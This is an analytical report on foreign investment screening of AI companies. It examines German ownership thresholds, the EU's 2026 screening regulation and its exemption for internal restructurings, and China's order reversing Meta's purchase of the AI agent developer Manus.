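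In the third case, a few employee shareholders in a subsidiary are enough to lose the exemption, although they make no obvious difference to security. As worded, the exemption also does not cover a transfer between two countries where the group already has companies in the ownership chain, even if neither country's authorities gain new powers. It does not cover transfers from a subsidiary up to its parent either, although the parent may not reach a new step if it already counted as holding all the votes.

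The country test can also be uncertain. Under the ordinance, it depends on where a company is managed, while the ministry's circular refers to subsidiaries incorporated under the same legal system. The two texts could lead to different results for a company registered in one country and run from another, in which case the ordinance should prevail.

Lawyers disagree about how much has to change. Gleiss Lutz reports that the exemption's narrow wording has repeatedly caused difficulties and expects the legislature to clarify it. Boewe thinks the exemption already essentially meets the EU's new minimum standard. Gleiss Lutz has the better argument on the wording, because the EU exemption does not require all the companies to be in one country.

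The change may come in a separate Investment Screening Act (*Investitionsprüfgesetz*), which would combine rules now divided between the ordinance and the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. In June 2026, the government had not yet started the legislative process, but Gleiss Lutz expected it to start soon. The act would implement the new EU rules and address problems from German practice. The list of compulsory filings will have to grow, especially to cover every company that develops, makes or sells goods with both civilian and military uses. Boewe notes that the government could also use the act to cover new facilities that foreign companies build themselves, which the ministry reviews only if they replace or anticipate a share purchase. Neither Gleiss Lutz nor Boewe describes a plan to change the ownership steps.

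### What happens between the steps

A purchase that leaves an investor's stake between two steps normally needs no filing, and the ministry cannot review it. The widest gap is from 50% to 75%. The ministry leaves this gap because a majority shareholder already has control. That reasoning is sound when votes decide who runs the company, but weaker when a shareholders' agreement gives a minority partner a veto. An investor with 51% of an AI developer could buy another 23% of the company from that partner and end the veto without a filing.

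Global Switch shows how an investor can pass the highest ownership step before buying out the last outside shareholder. If the company had been a German operator of critical infrastructure under the present rules, its first three share sales would each have required a filing. The last sale could have escaped review if the rules attributed all the votes of both consortia to Shagang, because Shagang would already have held 75.99% and passed the highest step before it bought the remaining 24.01%.

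The ministry can close some of these gaps by clearing a purchase on the condition that the investor reports any further purchase, however small, which the ministry can then review. It must justify the condition in each case. Its main example is a company where turnout is so low that an investor could block resolutions with less than 20% or win them with less than 40%, which officials would judge from attendance at past meetings. The condition is weaker than the approval requirement that CFIUS used in 2025, because reporting a purchase does not suspend it, as a compulsory filing would.

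Even this condition applies only if the investor buys more votes. As in the American and British examples, growth in the company's capabilities does not by itself require a filing. An investor might buy 51% of a German software company that later develops a model for cyber attacks. The company would then be on the list, but the investor would have to file only on reaching 75%, which it may never do. The ministry could probably still review the original purchase within five years of signing if it had not already cleared it. After that, the ministry would have to rely on other laws, such as export controls, to restrict what the investor does with the model.

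## The European Union: which internal restructurings escape review

From 17 January 2028, Germany will have to fit its ownership steps into the European Union's Regulation 2026/1386, which sets minimum rules for national screening laws but leaves each government to decide its own cases. The regulation exempts most reorganisations inside a corporate group. The main exception is a reorganisation that puts a company from a new "third country" (a country outside the EU) above the business.

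Linklaters lawyers Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026) report that all 27 member states already have a screening law, the last of which took effect in Cyprus in April 2026. The regulation mainly changes what these laws must cover. It does not apply to deals completed by its start date or already under review on that date.

### The gap after the Xella judgment

The new regulation replaces one from 2019, which had a large gap that became clear in July 2023 in a case about a quarry. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023) summarises the case. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy a Hungarian company that dug gravel, sand and clay. Xella's German parent had a Luxembourg parent, which belonged indirectly to a company in Bermuda, and the ultimate owner was an Irish national. The Hungarian minister prohibited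 the purchase because ownership from Bermuda might, in the longer term, endanger the region's supply of building materials.

The court held that the 2019 regulation did not apply, because it covered only investments by companies from outside the EU. Xella counted as an EU company even though a Bermuda company had majority control of it. The court also ruled that the prohibition breached the freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up and buy businesses across the EU. A government can restrict this freedom on security grounds only to meet a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Secure supplies of petroleum, telecommunications or energy can qualify as such an interest, but a regional supply of gravel does not.

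The judgment left an exception for circumvention, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023). Where there is no circumvention, the 2019 regulation would not cover a foreign technology group that buys a French AI developer through a long-established Dutch subsidiary. Several national laws did cover these purchases, but the judgment created uncertainty about those laws, as Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* explains. For such purchases, governments also could not rely on the EU's cooperation mechanism, through which they warn each other about risky deals.

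The new definition of foreign investment closes this gap. It covers an investment of any kind that a foreign investor makes itself or through a "foreign investor's subsidiary in the Union", which is any company formed under a member state's law that a foreign investor controls, directly or through other companies. The investor must make capital available to the target business, aim to create or maintain a lasting and direct link with it, and gain effective participation in its management or control.

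Under this definition, Xella's purchase would be a foreign investment. The Bermuda company is a foreign investor because it was formed under non-EU law, even though an EU citizen owns it. Hungary would probably still lose in court, because the recitals (the numbered explanations that open an EU law) repeat the court's standard for restricting the freedom of establishment. The regulation lets governments examine more purchases by EU subsidiaries but does not make those purchases easier to prohibit.

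The regulation does not cover an EU buyer without a foreign controller, even if foreign investors hold a large minority of its shares. Some national laws do cover such buyers, and member states can keep these rules, according to Noerr's *EU foreign investment screening reform*. The regulation's list of defined terms does not include "control", so two governments could disagree about whether a foreign investor with 40% of an EU company's shares and a veto over its budget controls the company.

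### The two tests for an internal restructuring

Article 1(5)(b) excludes internal restructurings from the regulation if the group passes an ownership test and a country test. The regulation's rules on filing, late reviews and cooperation do not apply to excluded restructurings.

The ownership test in Article 2(3) requires that the reorganisation not change the beneficial owner of the EU company at the bottom of the chain. The beneficial owner is usually a person who ultimately owns or controls the company, benefits from the investment, or has someone else hold it for them. For many listed companies, officials cannot identify such a person, so the beneficial owner is the highest identifiable company or trust in the chain.

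Under the country test, a group loses the exemption if it adds to the upstream ownership chain a "new legal entity" from a third country "not already represented" there. The chain includes only the owners above the EU company, not its sister companies. A Japanese group's sales subsidiary in Singapore, for example, does not make Singapore part of the chain above the group's Irish business. A new holding company in another EU country passes the test, but one in Norway or Switzerland may fail because, as Dechert points out, the regulation does not treat investors from those countries as equivalent to EU investors.

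Lawyers describe the country test differently. Barth and colleagues warn that a routine reorganisation may require a filing if it introduces a third-country entity that was not previously in the chain. Taken literally, this would cover adding a second American holding company to a chain that already had one. The article's text supports a narrower reading. A "new" entity is by definition not yet in the chain, so the words "not already represented" would be redundant unless they referred to the country.

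Recital 17 also refers to the new entity's home country, giving the example of one that can make companies share information for intelligence purposes without due process or oversight. Adding another company in a country already in the ownership chain would not normally bring the business under any new law.

### Where the recital goes further than the article

Recital 17 contains conditions that do not appear in the article. It describes exempt restructurings as operations that a group carries out solely to reorganise itself, and in particular those with three features:

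- No new foreign investor acquires ownership or control of the EU company or of a company above it.
- Foreign investors do not increase their shareholdings.
- Foreign investors gain no additional rights that could change their effective participation in management or control.

Suppose a founder owns 60% of an AI group, an American fund owns 10% and European investors own the rest. In a reorganisation, the fund exchanges some loans for shares, raising its stake to 30%, while the founder keeps 60%. The founder is arguably still the beneficial owner, and the United States was already in the chain. The reorganisation therefore seems to pass both tests in the articles, but it lacks the second feature in the recital.

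EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but a recital cannot override the text of an article. So a government that wanted to review the fund's larger stake could not simply treat the recital's list as extra conditions. It could argue instead that the fund's purchase was a separate investment made during a reorganisation, and that the exemption covers only the reorganisation. It could also argue that the people behind the fund had become beneficial owners, because the definition covers those who "own or control" the company and sets no minimum percentage. That argument is weaker, because recital 19 says a foreign investor generally has a single beneficial owner.

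The group could reply that "in particular" makes the recital's list a set of examples, so that restructurings with all three features are clearly exempt but others might be too. This is probably the better reading. Even so, the government has a good case when an outside shareholder increases its stake, because the shareholder has gained something that a mere reorganisation would not have given it. That case is harder to make when the shareholder gains only new rights.

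A member state could avoid the argument by writing a narrower exemption into its own law. The regulation sets minimum rules, and it does not appear to stop governments from reviewing restructurings outside its scope if they respect the freedom of establishment, so Germany could probably keep its narrower exemption. But the cooperation mechanism would not cover these reviews, so other governments and the European Commission would have no formal role in them.

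### Three reorganisations of a model developer

Consider an Irish company that develops a large general-purpose AI model. A Dutch holding company owns it, and a Japanese company owns the Dutch one. The Japanese founder holds 70% of the Japanese company, and an American fund holds the other 30%. The results for several changes would probably be as follows:

| Change | Same beneficial owner? | New third country in the chain? | Exempt? |
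|---|---|---|---|
| New Luxembourg holding company | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Cayman Islands holding company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second Japanese holding company | Yes | No | Yes |
| New American holding company | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fund can appoint four of the developer's seven directors | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Fund can appoint two directors and veto licences of the model weights | Probably | No | Probably, but the recital suggests otherwise |

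**A new country.** The group would lose the exemption if it inserted the Cayman company between the Japanese and Dutch companies to make fundraising easier, even though the founder still owned 70% of everything. The country test applies to every new third country, whatever its intelligence laws. Those laws matter later, when officials assess the risk. Legislators narrowed that part of the assessment late in the drafting, by limiting it to laws without due process or oversight, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026).

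According to recital 17, restructurings of this kind fall within the regulation, so a cautious group would file. The group might argue that there was no foreign investment to review because the Cayman company had only exchanged shares and had not made capital available to the developer. The definition of foreign investment gives that argument some support.

The country test would also apply if two French founders put an American company above a developer they owned directly. The American company would be a foreign investor even though both its owners were EU citizens. Officials could therefore examine the first step of a move abroad before a buyer appeared, as under the German rules.

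A second Japanese holding company should be exempt because Japan is already in the ownership chain. Read literally, the recital's first feature seems to rule this out, since the new company is a new foreign investor acquiring ownership of the developer. But the recital must mean an investor from outside the group. Otherwise, every new holding company outside the EU would lose the exemption, and the country test would have no purpose.

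The American holding company is a harder case, because the United States is in the chain only through the fund's 30% stake. The country test depends on whether a country is present in the chain, regardless of how much power the companies there have. The regulation does not define the chain or set a minimum stake for a country to count as represented. If 30% is enough, the group could give an American company full ownership of the developer without a review, even though the only American owner had been a minority shareholder.

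The group could also avoid the test by adding a Cayman company before 17 January 2028, because the Cayman Islands would then already be in the chain when it reorganises again. Or it could move an existing holding company's registration abroad, which some countries allow without the company becoming a new legal person. The move would bring in a new country but arguably no "new legal entity".

The founder and the fund could change the developer's management by shifting board powers, without moving any shares. If the fund gains the right to appoint four of the seven directors, it probably controls the developer. The people behind the fund would then become beneficial owners, and the exemption would not apply. If the fund gains only two seats and a veto over licences of the model weights, the founder probably remains the sole beneficial owner. The change would then meet both tests for the exemption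 in the articles, despite the recital's warning about additional rights.

A change outside the exemption must still be a foreign investment for the regulation to apply. The fund invested its money years ago and supplies none now. A government could argue that the definition includes investments that "maintain" a lasting link, and that the fund's money is still in the business. The regulation does not settle the point. This matters because a veto over licences or a board majority could affect who receives the weights far more than another holding company in the Cayman Islands would.

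The country test also does not cover transfers to the developer's subsidiaries or sister companies. If the Irish company copied its weights to a sister company in Singapore, the chain of owners above it would stay the same. Nobody would have invested in the Irish company, so the regulation would not normally apply.

### Influence without a majority

Investors outside the group must gain effective participation in management or control. Purely financial investments do not count if the investor has no intention of influencing the company. Decisive influence, meaning the ability to determine the company's commercial policy alone or jointly, certainly counts. Recital 15 adds a weaker form of influence, in which the investor can "materially impact" the company's policy, behaviour or decisions. This influence can come from shares, votes, significant board representation or contracts, which include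 "leverage resulting from supplier relationships".

That phrase could matter a lot for AI developers, which often depend on one supplier of computing power. Suppose a foreign cloud company buys 6% of a European developer and also supplies nearly all the chips on which it trains its models. The cloud company would have little say as a shareholder, but the developer may have to listen to it anyway if it can delay the next training run or raise the price of computing power. A government could consider both the shares and the supply contract.

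A supply contract alone would probably not meet the definition, which requires an investment and capital. The cloud company might pay for its shares partly in credits for computing time. The regulation does not specify whether these count as capital, although the words "an investment of any kind" suggest a broad approach.

Member states can set their own voting thresholds, and Freshfields notes that they will also have to choose a definition that companies can apply. But for listed activities, they must require prior authorisation of every foreign investment, including one that gives effective participation through a contract or board seats. A national law with only a 25% threshold would arguably miss some of these investments. Germany's rule on unusual board and veto rights may also fall short, because it does not require a filing.

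The regulation also lets member states decide when an existing investor must file again. It sets no ownership thresholds for refiling and has no rule for adding up a series of purchases. An investor that builds a holding from 10% to 80% could therefore file five times in one country and once in another. Member states must publish their thresholds and keep the guidance up to date.

### Which AI companies and data centres need clearance

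Article 4(15) requires prior authorisation for investments in companies that research or develop certain AI technologies. Annex I limits these to technology or know-how for two groups of models and systems:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systems based on them

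Both groups rely on definitions in the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American control on model weights, which BIS rescinded.

The wording of the first group is ambiguous, because "suitable for" space or defence might describe only the systems. If so, the group would cover every general-purpose model, and there would be no need to list models with systemic risk separately. The phrase therefore probably describes the models as well.

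The words "systems based on such models" could bring in many small companies. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on a licensed frontier model arguably develops a system based on a model with systemic risk. If so, a foreign buyer would need clearance even if the start-up had never trained a large model and did not hold the weights. The planned British rules, by contrast, exclude the use of AI licensed from others. National governments could explain in their guidance how closely a company's own technology must relate to the underlying model, but they cannot cover less than the regulation requires.

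In other respects the AI category is narrow. The regulation covers research, development and production for chips and quantum technology, but omits production for AI. A company that only runs or resells another developer's model seems to fall outside the category. So does the developer of a small specialised model for cyber attacks, unless it built that model on a general-purpose model in one of the two groups. That developer might still need clearance under the separate category for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

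The regulation has no separate category for data centres. Foreign investment in a digital infrastructure company requires prior authorisation only if the member state where the company is established considers it critical. The regulation gives cloud providers as an example of companies to assess, and A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* describes them as "potentially critical". A foreign buyer of a cloud company not considered critical may therefore have no duty to file under this heading, however many AI chips the company owns.

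Governments must assess national security and "vital societal functions" in light of the essential services the company provides. A cloud company that runs hospital records is an obvious candidate, but one that rents its chips to a single AI laboratory may not meet the test as easily, because a shutdown would not interrupt any public service. Landlords such as Global Switch are not among the regulation's examples, although a government could still designate them.

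Member states must decide which companies to designate and should reassess their choices regularly. Reassessing lets them respond when a site becomes more important, as Global Switch's London campus did. But a new designation does not by itself require an existing foreign owner to file, and would affect only later investments.

The rules on new facilities leave a wider gap. The regulation covers "greenfield investments", such as a foreign company building a new data centre in Europe, but does not require prior authorisation for them, so each country can decide whether to screen them. According to Dechert, the Commission and the European Parliament originally wanted to make screening compulsory, but member states objected. Barth and colleagues write that foreign investors who want to avoid the rules on acquisitions now prefer to build new facilities. The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator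 Act would put conditions on some large foreign investments, but the listed sectors are electric vehicles, batteries, solar technology and critical raw materials.

### Late reviews and attempts to avoid the rules

The regulation gives governments two look-back periods. If an investment did not need prior authorisation, the government must be able to review it for at least 15 months after completion, and national law can extend this to up to five years. If the investor should have filed but did not, or filed only after completion, the minimum is 24 months and there is no maximum.

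Suppose a foreign company buys an undesignated cloud business on 1 February 2028. A country that adopts the minimum period could no longer review the purchase after about 1 May 2029. The business might install its first large group of AI chips a few months later. A country with the five-year period could still act until early 2033. Investors would have an incentive to choose countries with shorter periods, which undermines the regulation's aim of equal protection across the EU.

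Screening authorities must also identify, prevent and address circumvention, and member states must give them enough resources to do so. This duty could help against nominee shareholders, for example, or a group that inserts a company in a new country shortly before the regulation applies. But the regulation does not define circumvention. Authorities would find it difficult to challenge a group with a plausible tax or financing reason for its structure, and they would first have to find out about a reorganisation that nobody had to report.

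### Purchases that add up across countries

National reviews can miss a risk that develops across several countries. Suppose a foreign investor buys a mid-sized AI cloud company in Ireland, then others in Spain, Poland, Sweden and Italy. Each government may see a modest purchase in its own market and clear it. The investor could then control a large part of the computing power available to European AI developers.

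Under Article 8(5), the Commission can send an opinion to all member states if it considers that two or more foreign investments, taken together, could harm security or public order. The opinion can cover completed investments. Recital 34 mentions investments by the same investor, investments with similar risks, and investments in the same target or infrastructure. The Commission could therefore issue an opinion on three funds from one country that each bought 15% of the same model developer, without having to prove that they had agreed to act together.

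The opinion is not binding. A government that has notified a relevant deal to the cooperation mechanism must give the opinion "due consideration" but makes the final decision itself. If the Commission asks for a meeting, the government must hold one. Within seven days after its decision takes effect, the government must also explain how far it took the opinion into account and why it disagreed with any part.

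This arrangement reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Barth and colleagues recount that Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to authorise or prohibit investments itself, but member states refused to give up the final decision. In *The Rise of the New EU FDI Screening Regulation*, Laprévote, Novak and colleagues (2026) describe the opinion on combined investments as part of the resulting compromise, and expect the duty to explain to create "peer pressure". That may sway a government that has overlooked a risk, but it is less likely to sway one that badly wants the investment.

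Timing also limits the opinion's effect. The regulation does not give governments a new power to reopen a clearance when later purchases make the earlier one look more dangerous. If the Commission issued its opinion after the investor had agreed to buy the fifth cloud company, Italy could still impose conditions on that purchase or prohibit it. But Ireland, Spain, Poland and Sweden might have no power under the regulation to act on the purchases they had already cleared.

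The Commission may also not hear about every purchase. Under the 2019 regulation, governments generally notified the deals they were screening. The new regulation requires notification mainly for higher-risk cases, such as purchases in the listed sectors by state-controlled or sanctioned investors, and some deals that go to an in-depth investigation. A private investor with a clean record could receive five quick clearances without any government having to notify the others, unless one government thought the deal could affect another country. The Commission can comment on an unnotified deal for up to 15 months after completion, but it would have to learn of the deal from the press, a competitor or another source.

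If the Commission does issue an opinion in time, the Italian government may find that the fifth purchase poses little danger to Italy. The regulation requires national laws to let governments consider risks to other member states, so Italy could not refuse to act merely because its own security was unaffected. It would still have to meet the standard from the Xella case if it restricted a purchase by the investor's EU subsidiary. The opinion could help show a serious threat, but the investor might argue that most of the threat came from the four purchases that other governments had already approved.

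## Manus: an AI company that moved abroad before its sale

The EU regulation lets officials examine a company's move to a new country before any buyer appears. China intervened in the Manus deal only after the company had moved and been sold. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its founders started the business in China, moved it to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to the American company Meta for about $2 billion that December. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and by September Manus was independent again.

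### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Manus' parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company launched its Manus agent in March 2025 and soon attracted the attention of American regulators. US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, cites a Semafor report that the US Treasury Department was investigating a Manus funding round that included the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark.

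In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore. It cut its Chinese workforce sharply, kept only core technical staff and stopped operating in China, according to media reports cited in the state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Gordon suggests that American scrutiny may have prompted the move, and that as a Singapore company Manus could also have found it easier to get advanced Nvidia chips. If so, Manus did not leave only to escape Chinese review, and that may not have been its main reason.

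Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. It did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that put it at more than $2 billion. Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service and to integrate it into its own products, according to *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a summary of the deal by the law firm Davis Polk. Meta also said that Manus would shut down its operations in China. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) gives 29 December as the date of the acquisition itself, so Chinese officials seem to have had no time to stop the deal between its announcement and completion.

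On 8 January 2026, the commerce ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, said that the ministry and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

Chinese authorities later barred two founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report that Gordon cites. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus*, a partly machine-written article, dates the bans to March. *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, identifies them as chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks about concessions, such as the founders' departure,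 continued until the government prohibited the deal.

### What the government announced

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, announced in a single sentence that its foreign investment review office had prohibited foreign investment in the acquisition of Manus, in accordance with laws and regulations, and had required the parties to withdraw from the deal. Asked about the decision the next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China conducts these reviews according to law. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and said it expected "an appropriate resolution".

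The NDRC announced which office had acted and what it had decided, but it did not name a security risk, a sensitive technology or a Chinese company that Meta had acquired. It also did not specify what Meta had to return or by when. The Wall Street Journal reported a deadline of several weeks for restoring all Chinese assets and removing transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, with possible penalties for failing to comply.

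Observers have had to work out the reasons themselves. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, infers four concerns: the transfer of important AI technology, the movement of Chinese data abroad, an apparent attempt to evade Chinese rules, and competition with the United States. Zhou believes the last may have mattered most. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategically important and thinks Beijing may have acted because the company had so clearly tried "Singapore-washing", or presenting itself as Singaporean to shed its Chinese origins.

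These explanations have different implications for other companies. A developer without sensitive technology could still move abroad and sell itself if officials cared mainly about the technology, but it might face an order if they wanted to discourage relocation.

### The rules on security review

The NDRC office reviews investments under China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. According to Zhou, the Measures cover direct and indirect foreign investments in China, including new facilities and purchases of shares or assets. They also cover shares that a foreign investor buys on a stock exchange.

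Foreign investors must file before investing in military and related sectors, or near military facilities. They must also file before gaining actual control of a business in a longer list of important sectors. That list includes energy, infrastructure, transport, finance, information technology and internet services, "key technologies", and "other important fields". An AI agent could fall under several of these headings, and "other important fields" gives officials wide discretion.

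In China, an investor with more than 50% of the equity has actual control. A smaller shareholder also has it if its votes give it material influence over shareholder or board decisions, as does an investor that can materially influence the company's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology in some other way. This is broader than the British duty to notify, which does not cover material influence alone. A foreign fund with 10% of a Chinese developer and a veto over licences of its model weights would probably have actual control. The 50% figure is the only percentage in Zhou's summary, which includes no further ownership thresholds like Germany's, so it is unclear whether an investor that already has control at 30% would have to file again on its way to full ownership.

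Officials have 15 business days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, and they can extend the special review. If they prohibit a transaction, they can make the parties end it, sell the shares or assets, or restore the situation that existed before the deal. Zhou mentions no time limit for imposing these measures after a deal closes. A party that fails to file can face sanctions that affect its credit record. The NDRC did not say whether Meta should have filed.

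### Why a sale in Singapore counted as an investment in China

The Measures cover investment in China, and Manus was a Singapore company when Meta bought it. The simplest explanation for how they could apply is that Meta invested in China indirectly. If the Singapore group still owned a Chinese company, Meta acquired that company too. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*, a Taiwanese news report, gives some evidence that it did by referring to an original Butterfly Effect company in Beijing that went through the sale and the buyback. The reported demand to restore Chinese assets also suggests that the deal included some.

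But a remaining subsidiary would more easily justify an order to separate it than an order to undo the whole purchase. If the subsidiary had only a lease and a few computers left, Meta could have returned it and kept almost everything else.

Zhou argues that Chinese regulators consider the substance of a business as well as the location of its holding company. On this view, they can still treat a company as Chinese if its technology, people, data or operations remain closely tied to China. The possible links in the Manus case each have a weakness as a basis for investment review:

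| Link to China | Evidence in the Manus case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The founders began in China, and officials noted the company's reliance on Chinese talent | Engineers can move abroad without anyone investing in China |
| Technology | Butterfly Effect launched the agent while it was based in Beijing | The code may already have left China when Meta bought it |
| Remaining companies | A Beijing company apparently survived the move | It may have had little business left |
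| Earlier transfers | The headquarters and key staff moved about five months before the sale | The move did not itself bring in Meta as an owner |

Officials can best address relocation before a sale by examining the earlier transfers. The Measures cover the purchase of a Chinese company's assets, so if a Singapore company took over the Beijing company's code, officials might treat that as the first step of a single transaction that ended with Meta. This argument would be convincing if the founders already had a sale in mind when they moved, but weaker if they moved because of American investment and chip rules and Meta made an offer later.

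All four links were present to some degree, so the order does not show whether one alone would have been enough. A start-up whose Chinese founders wrote all their code in Singapore, for example, would have only the link through its staff. Under Zhou's test, the Measures would probably not cover it, but the NDRC has not confirmed that test.

### Export controls and the move itself

In Caixin's account, the commerce ministry did not mention foreign investment review in its January statement. The laws it named fit the founders' departure better than Meta's purchase. China's export controls require companies to get permission before they transfer certain technologies abroad. China's outbound-investment rules cover Chinese investors that put money or assets into foreign businesses, and could have applied if the founders used a Chinese company to set up the one in Singapore.

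Zhou thinks that Manus' algorithms, system architecture and methods for coordinating several AI models may have needed export approval. Manus does not appear to have had its own large foundation model, so the technology in question was probably the software around other developers' models. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article says that Zhan Kai, a lawyer at Yuanda Partners, similarly believes that tools for planning, memory and using other software might be on China's restricted list, and that moving the code to Singapore could have led regulators to get involved. The digest also reports that Jason Jia, of the law firm Zhong Lun, identified software that learns users' preferences as a possible problem, although evidence would be hard to obtain.

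If these lawyers are right, the breach may have occurred in mid-2025, when the company moved its code abroad. The government could have investigated then, without waiting for a foreign buyer. But officials would have needed to know what the company was transferring, and a start-up can copy its code in an afternoon when it moves offices.

Officials probably chose investment review for practical reasons. The Measures expressly allow them to undo a purchase, whereas a penalty for an illegal export would not by itself make Meta return its shares. The NDRC also avoided having to show publicly that particular software was on a restricted list. Export concerns may still have shaped officials' demands, because the reported requirement to remove technology from Meta's systems goes well beyond returning shares.

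### How far the deal has been undone

China had little direct power over Meta's servers and engineers, most of which were presumably abroad. It had more influence over the founders, two of whom could not leave the country, and over Chinese investors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, three early Manus investors, planned to cooperate. UK ministers had no comparable influence over the foreign owners of FTDI, whose forced sale took much longer.

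By early June, Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. An internal memo told employees to move their existing projects onto Meta's systems. The two businesses were not yet fully separate, because users could still connect Manus to Instagram and Meta's advertising manager.

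Meta had already paid the former investors, which made returning the shares harder. The founders discussed raising about $1 billion for a buyback. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cited a report that early investors planned to pay $2 billion and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The founders and investors did buy the company back, according to an AFP report cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

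Manus announced on 1 September that it had resumed independent operations under its founding team. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) also reported this. Meta had owned Manus for about eight months, far less time than Nexperia owned Newport Wafer Fab.

After the buyback, Manus had a different set of owners than before its sale. In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026). Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund also took part. Benchmark is not among the investors named. When Manus resumed independent operations, it did not disclose its new shareholdings or how it had divided intellectual property with Meta, according to UDN.

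That division matters more than the shares if the government was concerned about technology. Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta had integrated their work into its own systems. Meta can delete the Manus code, but, as with model weights, nobody can prove that no copy survives. Deletion also doesn't remove what people learned. An engineer who spent several months working on Manus might know how it divides a long task among several models, and could build something similar at Meta without copying any code.

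Manus deleted data that certain users had generated since 29 December, but first let them make a backup that they could restore two days later. Much of that data will therefore have returned to the same service under its new owners. Manus attributed the deletion to its separation from Meta and to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. Privacy law outside China may have been part of the reason.

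The order also left the relocation largely in place. Lianhe Zaobao reported in December that Manus was still in Singapore, with more than 100 employees, and had kept its presence in Japan and San Francisco. It has started to rebuild in China, hiring in Beijing and developing products for the domestic market. Xiao has also set up a new, wholly owned software company in Beijing, though with registered capital of only 1,000 yuan. These steps may reflect official pressure, but Manus also has commercial reasons to return, since it has just lost its American owner and gained Chinese funding.

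The authorities have since lifted the travel bans on Xiao and Ji, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Both appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an AFP report on Boursorama.

### Closing a loophole or following companies abroad

Supporters of the order can argue that founders could otherwise easily avoid investment review by moving their company abroad before selling it. The government would lose the same technology as in a direct sale, but without a chance to review the deal. This argument is persuasive in the case of Manus, because Butterfly Effect launched its agent from China in March 2025 and Meta owned the company before the end of the year.

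It is unclear when a company stops being Chinese for this purpose. Suppose a team leaves Beijing with an early prototype, hires mostly foreign engineers and rewrites the product over the next five years. Its founders are still Chinese, and a few methods from the prototype survive. Neither the one-sentence order nor Zhou's test of a material connection sets a date after which they can sell without Chinese approval. A buyer would have to price in the risk of Beijing undoing the deal, even if every party and asset were abroad.

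Gordon expects that some founders may respond by starting their companies abroad, because staying in China cuts them off from American money and chips, while leaving later invites Chinese scrutiny. If many did so, the order would protect existing Chinese technology but leave China with less of it in future. Investors in Chinese AI companies also warned that such orders could scare off foreign backers, according to The Decoder.

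Manus' recovery is only limited evidence against that warning. Press reports put its value at about $4 billion, double the price Meta reportedly paid, although the company has not confirmed this. But several investors in the October round already knew Manus, so their willingness to invest is weak evidence that an American fund would back the next Chinese start-up.

A review at the time of the move would be easier to defend, because officials could examine the code while it was still in China and the founders could learn whether the government objected before they looked for a buyer. The government would still need a clear definition of a move, since a company can send its engineers and software abroad without moving its registered office.

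### Later controls on funding, listings and takeovers

China appears to be moving its checks earlier. Shortly before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot AI and ByteDance had received warnings. Such a rule could cover small minority investments that give the investor no control. It would also apply when many founders are first thinking about moving abroad.

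According to reports cited by Lianhe Zaobao, China may also no longer approve overseas stock market listings by "red-chip" companies, which do business in China through a holding company abroad. Founders would then have fewer ways to repay foreign investors, even if they kept their operations in China.

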